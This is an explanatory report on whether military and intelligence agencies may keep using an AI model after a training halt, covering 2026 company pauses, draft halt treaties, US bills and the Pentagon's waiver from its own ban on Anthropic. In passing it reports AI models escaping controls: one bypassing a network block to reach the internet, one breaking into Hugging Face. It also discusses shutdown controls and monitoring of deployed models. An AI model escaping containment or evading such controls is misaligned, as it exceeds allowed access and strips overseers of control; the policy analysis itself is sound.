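# National security exemptions for military and intelligence use of a halted AI model

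## What a training halt stops, and what an exemption would allow

A training halt stops further training of an AI model, or of all models above some level. A developer can decide on one, a legislature can pass one into law, and states can agree on one. A national security exemption (some writers call it a carve-out) frees defence or intelligence agencies from the limits on use that accompany a halt. The issue comes up because the model whose test results or behaviour caused the alarm still exists and runs after a halt, so someone has to decide whether an army or an intelligence service may go on using it when other people may not.

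No international halt on training frontier (the most capable) models is in force. The halts in 2026 were short, and individual companies chose to impose them on their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any of its development over safety. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed a network block and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security of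 its weights.

### Why a halted model still runs

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which often number in the hundreds of billions or more. In the first stage, pretraining, the weights start at random values. The computer predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make well-graded attempts more likely. When training stops, whether at the planned end or earlier, the weights stay at their last values. Developers save copies along the way, so even an interrupted run usually leaves a model that works.

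Inference is running the model to get answers or actions. The computer uses the weights to process a request and generate output one token at a time, without changing them. Inference requires a copy of the weights and enough chips, but nothing further from the developer.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token and running the trained model takes about two. Consider a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, all active at every step, and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 60 billion times less. At one byte per weight, the model is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable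 drive. An inspector who looks only for computations the size of a training run would not detect the model being used.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still cut off use. OpenAI has built a control for this, which it calls a Control Room, into its inference servers. ITHome says it can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. This kind of control can't stop a copy that an agency runs on a separate, classified network, so it matters a good deal whether an exemption gives the agency the weights or only lets it send requests to the developer.

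### Four acts that a halt may or may not cover

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "halt" to mean a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, lasting until the field has good grounds for confidence that it can resume safely. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours such a halt. The company halts of 2026 covered much less, and they differed in how they treated four acts.

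Training a successor is one of the acts a halt can cover. Anthropic's delay applies to such training, and its existing models stayed on sale throughout. But use and training overlap, because an existing model can help build the next one by writing code and running experiments. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for that work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A defence laboratory with an exemption for a halted model could use it to develop military AI without changing the model's weights. A halt meant to prevent successors would have to prohibit this explicitly.

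Further training of the halted model is a separate act from using it. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued. Further training also includes fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a model to one customer. An intelligence agency might want a version that reads its report formats, or one that refuses fewer requests. Fine-tuning the invented model above on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the original run, and could fall below almost any ceiling on training computation. The resulting model would also have different weights from the one the developer tested. Permission to "use" a halted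 model doesn't settle whether the agency may fine-tune it.

Closing a halted model to customers does not reduce the risk from its use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Once a model reaches internal deployment, staff can connect it to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal systems, and the company relies more heavily on alignment and live monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats sabotage by a misaligned AI as mainly a danger within AI companies for now, and adds that the danger may later extend to systems deployed within government. An agency that connects a halted model to its own files and networks recreates the conditions of internal deployment in a more sensitive place.

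Most exemptions concern use by outsiders. A deployment restriction limits who may use a model and for what, and it can exist with or without a limit on training. Such restrictions already vary in strictness. For example, Anthropic's filters block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, but the company exempts some trusted users from them under access controls.

### What sets a halt off

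A halt trigger is the test result, capability level or incident that brings a halt into effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability. Fortune reported that OpenAI committed in the framework to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, so that it could work out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The August pause began before OpenAI concluded, on 1 September, that its model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause: a break-in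 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model, and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The trigger is also changing, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a rule under which a missing document would be enough to stop training.

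Anthropic's trigger for a halt depends partly on its competitors. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a halt can end even if the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic will also delay if all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments of their own, until it can match them. In other cases, it promises only to seriously consider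 a pause.

### Four forms of exemption

Exemptions take four basic forms. The sample clauses here are invented.

- A scope exclusion keeps military or national security activity outside the rule from the start. "This Act does not apply to AI systems used for national defence."
- A waiver releases an agency, case by case and on application, from a rule that otherwise binds it. "The minister may permit a named agency to use a halted model for up to 180 days."
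- An access list lets named organisations use a model that is closed to everyone else. "Only the twelve bodies in Annex B may send requests to the model."
- A capped allowance limits the exempt use in quantity or place, and the holder declares it to others and opens it to inspection. "Each party may run one halted model on up to 1,000 chips at a declared site."

The forms can overlap, and they differ in the records they create. Under a scope exclusion, no agency has to ask permission, so there may be no record of which models the military runs. A waiver produces an application and a decision, though both may be secret. A developer that controls the servers can keep an access list without any law; approved users regained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after a government-ordered suspension in June 2026. Of the four forms, only the capped allowance includes a duty towards other parties.

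### Five questions for every case

Five questions can be used to compare arrangements as different as a company policy and an arms treaty. The first is who decides. It may be the developer, a minister, a court or an international body, and sometimes it is the agency that wants the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployment plans. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. A defence ministry that grants its own exemption is judging its own need, and it has no equivalent officer unless the law creates one.

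The exemption also has to specify which uses it allows. The obvious limit is "defensive use only", which is hard to draw in cybersecurity because the same skills serve both attack and defense. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges this. An agency that finds an unknown flaw can report it to the software's maker for repair, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's systems. The model does the same work in both cases, so the limit has to govern what the agency does with the result.

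An exemption could limit the number of copies, chips, sites, users or requests, and these limits have different effects. A cap on requests restricts the scale of an operation, but even a single request could be dangerous. A cap on copies does more to prevent theft, because each additional site that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

The fourth question is who can verify that the parties to a halt are keeping it. Even a halt with no military involvement can be hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected to Anthropic's delay, arguing that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day training begins. Anthropic also exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day wait, and decides itself which work qualifies. Official secrecy adds to the difficulty. Anthropic lists national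 security restrictions among its reasons for redacting public risk reports, and its outside reviewers, who may see the unredacted version, must keep national security matters confidential.

Finally, the permission may run to a fixed date, lapse unless someone renews it, end when the halt does, or have no end. If the developer hosts the model, it can end an agency's access by closing an account. It is much harder to end access if the agency has its own copy of the weights, because someone has to delete that one-terabyte file and then satisfy the other parties that no duplicate remains.

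### The basic disagreement

Supporters of an exemption argue that the major powers will never join a halt without one, because a state will not give up a defensive tool it already has, especially if it suspects that a rival has one too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious AI, and opposes a pause in development partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He does not discuss military exemptions there, but the case for one starts from the same premise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also count defence against cyber threats among the things AI already strengthens.

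Opponents answer that a model judged too dangerous for everyone else remains dangerous when the military uses it. If it escaped its controls in a company's test, it may do the same on a military network. They also expect rivals to reject a rule that exempts only one country's agencies, although states sometimes accept unequal terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. Barnett and Scher list an arms race and the breaking of international norms among the drawbacks of a US national project to dominate AI, and opponents see an exemption for one country's agencies as a smaller step in that direction.

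## Draft agreements to halt frontier training and what they say about military use

Researchers have drafted halt agreements clause by clause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who like Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It has fifteen articles, most with a commentary. No article exempts armed forces or intelligence services from the halt, and none covers their use of existing models. The paper discusses the military mainly as an owner of secret data centres.

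The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead it as the first two members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that would run the agreement day to day.

### Training limits that bind armies too

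Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. The main ceiling is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The hypothetical trillion-weight model from the previous section took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 120 times the main ceiling. Its owner could keep and run it, but any further training run could use at most 1/1,200 of the compute used in the original run.

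Each government promises not to conduct the banned training runs or permit them in its jurisdiction. The ban therefore applies to army laboratories as well as companies, with no exclusion for defence.

An intelligence agency could still fine-tune the hypothetical model on about 1.7 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, the level at which it would have to tell anyone. That is roughly a quarter of a million 5,000-word reports, probably plenty to teach the model the agency's formats or weaken its refusals. Above that level, the agency would have to show its training code and data to the Technical Body's staff, and an American agency would need a Chinese inspector's signature. The commentary says the access rules should protect classified data, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. But the Technical Body may also ask for copies of the model, including the final version.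 Few intelligence services would agree to this, so in practice the monitoring threshold would probably limit how much classified training they do.

The research rules restrict armed forces less. They limit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but permit and encourage work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics and "robotics for specific tasks". The article does not bar weapons, so a defence laboratory could presumably keep developing a navigation system for drones.

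The draft agreement also allows exceptions, called "carveouts". Its examples are driverless cars, medical uses and tests of a model's safety. The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, may add other work that seems safe. An exception can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The list does not mention defence, though its wording could be read to include it. A ministry that wanted to train a large military model would have to persuade the Director-General that the work was safe, and either Washington or Beijing could still veto it. Although this is formally a waiver, it looks close to useless as a route to military AI for either of the two leading powers, because its main rival could block it.

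### Secret data centres

The rules on chips would affect militaries more than the rules on training. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to be in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would give the Technical Body a register of the location, type and quantity of these chips, then update it at least every 90 days. The Technical Body would pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A third country that joined, such as France or India, would in effect tell both of them where its army keeps its AI chips.

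Inspectors would then continuously verify how the owners use the chips. In the draft's only concession to military secrecy, Article VII allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". The commentary explains that intelligence agencies and militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues still insist on checks that nobody uses these sites for dangerous AI work. They also concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if other states see it as unfair.

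The concession eases inspection of a site but leaves the training ban in force there. If the Technical Body can't be sure enough what a group of chips is doing, the owner must still switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The article has no exception for defence, so an air force that refused all access would lose the use of its chips, at least on paper.

Some of the proposed checks would be very awkward for an intelligence service, such as rerunning a sample of the work that the operator has declared to see whether the results match. This would be a nuisance for a company running a customer-service bot, but an agency could have to hand over the intercepted messages it asked the model to summarise, unless engineers can build a system that reveals only whether the results match. The drafters want inspectors to learn only what they need, and they name military secrets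 as an example of what to protect, but they leave the methods to be worked out.

Article X requires the agreement's information office to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, in which inspectors visit a suspected site and the host must let them in within 24 hours. But each challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own bases, which other members could not do.

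Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to spy on what rivals do inside military facilities, and they rely on whistleblowers to fill part of the gap. Their draft protects public officials and contractors who report violations, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them, and requires governments to offer them asylum. An engineer with a security clearance who reported a secret training run at an army site would be covered. It is unclear whether any government would extend this protection to its own intelligence staff.

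### Using a model that already exists

None of these rules settles what an agency may do with a halted model. The draft forbids governments to deploy superintelligence, but a model can be dangerous enough to alarm its developer and still fall far short of that definition. The commentary treats running old models that fall short of it as permitted. If a monitored training run produces worrying capabilities, the Technical Body can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. The order applies to training, and Article IV has no rule about running the saved copy of the model.

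The drafters had a practical reason for leaving old models alone. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument is sound for open models, but not for a model that has never left its developer's servers. A government could restrict the use of such a model quite easily, so drafters who leave it out do so by choice.

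Scher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm when run, governments must control inference as well as training. Their framework concentrates on training, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They expected the problem to be manageable because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that the longer capabilities kept advancing before an agreement, the harder it would become to check use, and that it might become impossible. OpenAI has since placed Astra in its Critical category for cyber capability, so an agreement signed now would have to deal with models whose use is a large part of the danger.

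The draft's 16-chip limit would do little to constrain that use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the invented model's 1,000-gigabyte file and some working data. By simple arithmetic, the chips could produce at most about eight 1,000-token answers per second, and the real rate would be lower. That would still be enough for a small team of cyber operators, and an agency could run the model this way in an undeclared room without breaking the agreement. The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes it a sensible limit on training.

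Each government would therefore decide for itself whether its military and intelligence agencies could keep using a halted model. Suppose an American developer's model proves dangerously good at breaking into computer systems, and the US government closes it to the public but lets its signals intelligence agency keep a copy. China could not cite any clause to object. It could do the same with a Chinese model, and both governments would in effect have excluded their own use from the agreement's scope, without having to declare the number of copies, the purpose or an end date. A member state with no frontier developer would not benefit, since the draft gives no government access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees.

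The agreement itself would also give governments a reason to want the halted model, since a cyber command could plausibly argue that it needs the model to enforce the halt. Article XII permits members, as a last resort, to stop a superintelligence project by sabotaging it with cyber operations or destroying its hardware. Members would also rely on their intelligence agencies, including their cyber capabilities, to find hidden chips.

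Scher and colleagues come closest to a rule on military use in an appendix that sketches a path to the full agreement. First, the American and Chinese heads of state would pledge "No First Use" of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Next, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware but not its weights. The drafters present this sequence as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. A promise not to strike first assumes that both militaries can still strike back, so it would restrict how they use a model but allow them to have one. Combined with the chip register, the yearly reports would supply much of what a capped allowance needs, but both sides would still have to agree on a number for the cap.

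### The treaty draft published with the book

An earlier text from the same institute, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives less power to the United States and China. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The drafters admit they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Their fifteen articles also contain no clause on military use of existing models.

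The earlier draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other member states would elect ten more. A simple majority of the Council could order a challenge inspection, so the United States could lose a vote and have to admit inspectors to an air base, although it could still reject individual members of the team. The later draft removes that possibility because it requires consensus. This change probably makes the agreement easier for the two largest AI powers to sign, but it also makes their military sites the hardest to check.

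A single rival could block a military exception to the training limits under the later draft, but not under this one, because no member of this Council would have a veto. The treaty draft also requires inspectors to consider a site's national security sensitivity. It does not guarantee that foreign inspectors will have less physical access, a provision that Scher and colleagues added.

The agreement's research ban would affect military users more. It covers improvements to AI methods that would make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, but not techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged. An army could therefore write better prompts for a halted model but not develop a better way to retrain it.

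### Leaving as an alternative to an exemption

A state that wants its military options back can also withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement should end and when a member may leave it. The paper assumes a cap on training computation like the one above, with China and the NATO countries as members. In ranking the qualities that conditions for loosening the cap should have, Finke puts accuracy in tracking the real risk first and preserving sovereignty second, ahead of precedent and ease of verification. Finke reasons that governments will change their minds about AI quickly, and that a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. Finke adds that sovereignty matters less to states that strongly believe in the danger. If so, demand for military exemptions should also fall as governments become more frightened.

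Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening the cap. If members can't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead.

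Both drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also allow withdrawal for extraordinary events, but on much harsher terms. The departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its larger groups of chips. After it leaves, it could still be sabotaged or attacked if it appears to be building superintelligence. A general who fears losing a defensive tool would find Finke's terms far easier to accept. But Finke's terms are also easier to abuse, because a member could prepare a new training run during the notice period and start it as soon as the period ends.

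An exit clause is a poor substitute for a clear rule on military use, because it forces a government to choose between giving up a capability and leaving the agreement. Governments have chosen to leave before. Finke recalls that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered his government's ability to protect people from terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks. A narrow exemption might have kept the United States in the treaty, but it might also have defeated the treaty's purpose.

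Finke does not propose a military exemption, and under the paper's assumptions nobody would need one, since using systems at least as powerful as today's would probably still be allowed. Secret military use could still distort decisions about loosening the cap. One possible condition for loosening it is an absence of harmful AI incidents, which Finke rates as easy to verify, but an accident on a classified network might never be counted.

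### Pacing proposals and bills in Congress

Amodei's proposals would slow development without a general halt. He has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used for AI research. As described, the rule would let an intelligence service use the model for espionage or cyber defence from the first day. But if the law did not bind a defence laboratory that does its own AI research, the government would have an advantage of two or three months over every company.

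US courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, unless Congress indicates otherwise. An American bill that bans training by persons or companies could therefore bind a federal laboratory's contractors but not the laboratory itself, even if the bill has no defence exemption.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets federal safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate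 the field. In a statement from his office, Sanders spoke of a pause "at home and around the world" and criticized "Big Tech oligarchs". The ban on deployment, if it binds the government, would stop an agency such as the Pentagon from running a superintelligent system that someone had already built, but the pause in development would leave today's models in service, including those the armed forces use.

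Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until national safeguards exist, Converge Digest reported. This would limit future computing capacity, but an agency with a halted model on servers it already owns could keep using it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would deal more directly with existing models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.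 The director oversees agencies that may depend on the model, and could warn the department about a danger known only to those intelligence agencies or press it to preserve their access.

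## The 2025 US defence contracts and the Pentagon's waiver from its own ban on Anthropic

American defence agencies came to depend on commercial AI models well before any developer halted one. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements with the same ceiling each. The office's announcement, carried in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, gives the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office work. An agentic system carries out a task as well as planning it. In the example from Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, a chatbot can plan a holiday, while an agent can also book the hotel with the traveller's credit card.

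A ceiling is the most that the government may spend, and it can spend far less. The four agreements would total $800 million only if the office used every option to buy more work later, which Breaking Defense noted wasn't guaranteed. Even the full sum was modest for the companies, since OpenAI alone reported $10 billion in annualised revenue that June. A supplier could afford to lose such a contract, which may be why the Pentagon later threatened more than cancellation.

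### What the contracts put in place

For a halt, where the models are used matters more than how much the contracts are worth. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It was deployed there through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company (DefenseScoop, 2026). The armed forces were using it in the war with Iran, mainly to sort and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. He said a human was still in the loop, but AI was doing analysis that used to take days.

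Taking a model out of such a system is slow. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that staff must remove each integration separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it handles classified data. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A halt that required an agency to stop using a model overnight would run into the same problem.

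The Pentagon depends less on any single model in GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work. It opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and counted over 1.3 million users by May 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so staff who lose one chatbot there can open another. The portal may also be less embedded in daily work than the numbers suggest. The Pentagon claimed that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it, but an official told Vincent of being unable to build agents there or connect the portal to an inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

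The full texts of the 2025 agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they have a clause on suspending service, withdrawing a model or delivering updates. The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's agreement was for two years. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further role in deployment. It can't see users' prompts, and it can't access, change or shut down a copy once it is in service. A monitor in Claude Gov, the government version, records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

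If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in a model it had already delivered and halted all its own work, the Pentagon's copy would keep running. Replacing that copy would be slow because Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations. A training halt would prevent that replacement, giving the Pentagon a strong reason to keep the flawed copy. If Anthropic had promised newer models during the contract, it might also be in breach, unless the contract made an exception for a halt.

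### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The restrictions were already looser than those for ordinary customers, and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. According to the district court, Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

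Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be very grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so permitting any "lawful" use would allow too much. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

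The Pentagon answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, so Anthropic's limits only gave a private company a say over the military. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department would not let any company dictate terms for operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

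Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had a more practical fear. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid, an inquiry Anthropic called routine. Michael told Fortune (2026) that it made him wonder what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such operation. Anthropic could not have switched off a deployed copy, but Michael's worry about refusals was reasonable because a model learns in training to refuse some requests, and that behaviour stays in its weights wherever it runs.

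Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered a way round the limits at a meeting in December 2025, under which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He later described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The Pentagon found it intolerable that the developer would decide whether to grant a waiver. Armed forces would probably object just as strongly to a halt agreement that required them to ask an international inspectorate for permission during a battle. Any waiver meant for wartime would have to settle the terms in advance.

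On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later observed, the two threats conflict, because one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential. The second threat matters more for a halt, because the government may try to overrule a developer that halts a model and refuses to supply it to the military.

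Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". By May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for networks that carry secret and more highly classified data, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some were still finalising their contracts. Anthropic was not among the eight. The department now used the wording "lawful operational use", according to DW.

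The Pentagon also seems to have wanted the replacement to behave differently. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reported in September on documents that hint at such a request, though the meaning of the contract language is disputed. The request would be natural given Michael's worry about a refusal in combat. It would be riskier with a halted model, because the altered version would need new testing just when the developer had stopped work.

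### A ban with a waiver attached

In a post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, "effective immediately". In the same post, he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The ban therefore contained an exemption from the start, and the forces fighting in Iran could keep using Claude. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

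The waiver came in a memo dated 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. She gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work by the same deadline and certify that they had. But units could apply to keep using them past the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters (2026). Davies would consider only "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". Units also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

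CBS News reported that Davies reserved the decision for herself. This is stricter than letting each command exempt itself, and she had some reason to grant few exemptions, since her office had jointly recommended the designation. But she still worked for the department that wanted the model, and the reported terms give Congress, the courts and outside experts no part in the decision.

"Mission-critical" could cover most of what a military does in wartime, so the main limit is the requirement that there be "no viable alternative". That requirement became harder to meet as the year went on, because the Pentagon cleared competing models for classified work. It might be much easier to meet for a halted model. Developers tend to halt a model because it can do something that earlier ones can't. An agency that wants that ability could truthfully say that nothing else provides it, so the most dangerous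 uses would be the first to qualify under the Pentagon's wording.

The memo itself contains a similar tension. It told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, but the commanders of those systems could most easily show that their work was mission-critical.

Neither CBS News nor Reuters reported any limit on the number of copies, users or requests under a waiver, though Davies could have chosen to require such limits in a unit's risk plan. They also reported no expiry date for waivers, so a unit could presumably keep using Claude until she withdrew its waiver or the ban ended.

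Outsiders would have struggled to check any of this. The press obtained the memo through leaks, and Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. Contractors reported their own use through an online form, and some may not have known its full extent, because software companies often build on each other's products. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests" for this reason. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many units applied or how many waivers Davies granted.

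The Pentagon may have needed few exemptions, because the deadline moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and the March memo's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the March memo but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Every unit therefore got 33 days more than Hegseth had announced, without having to apply or give a reason. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

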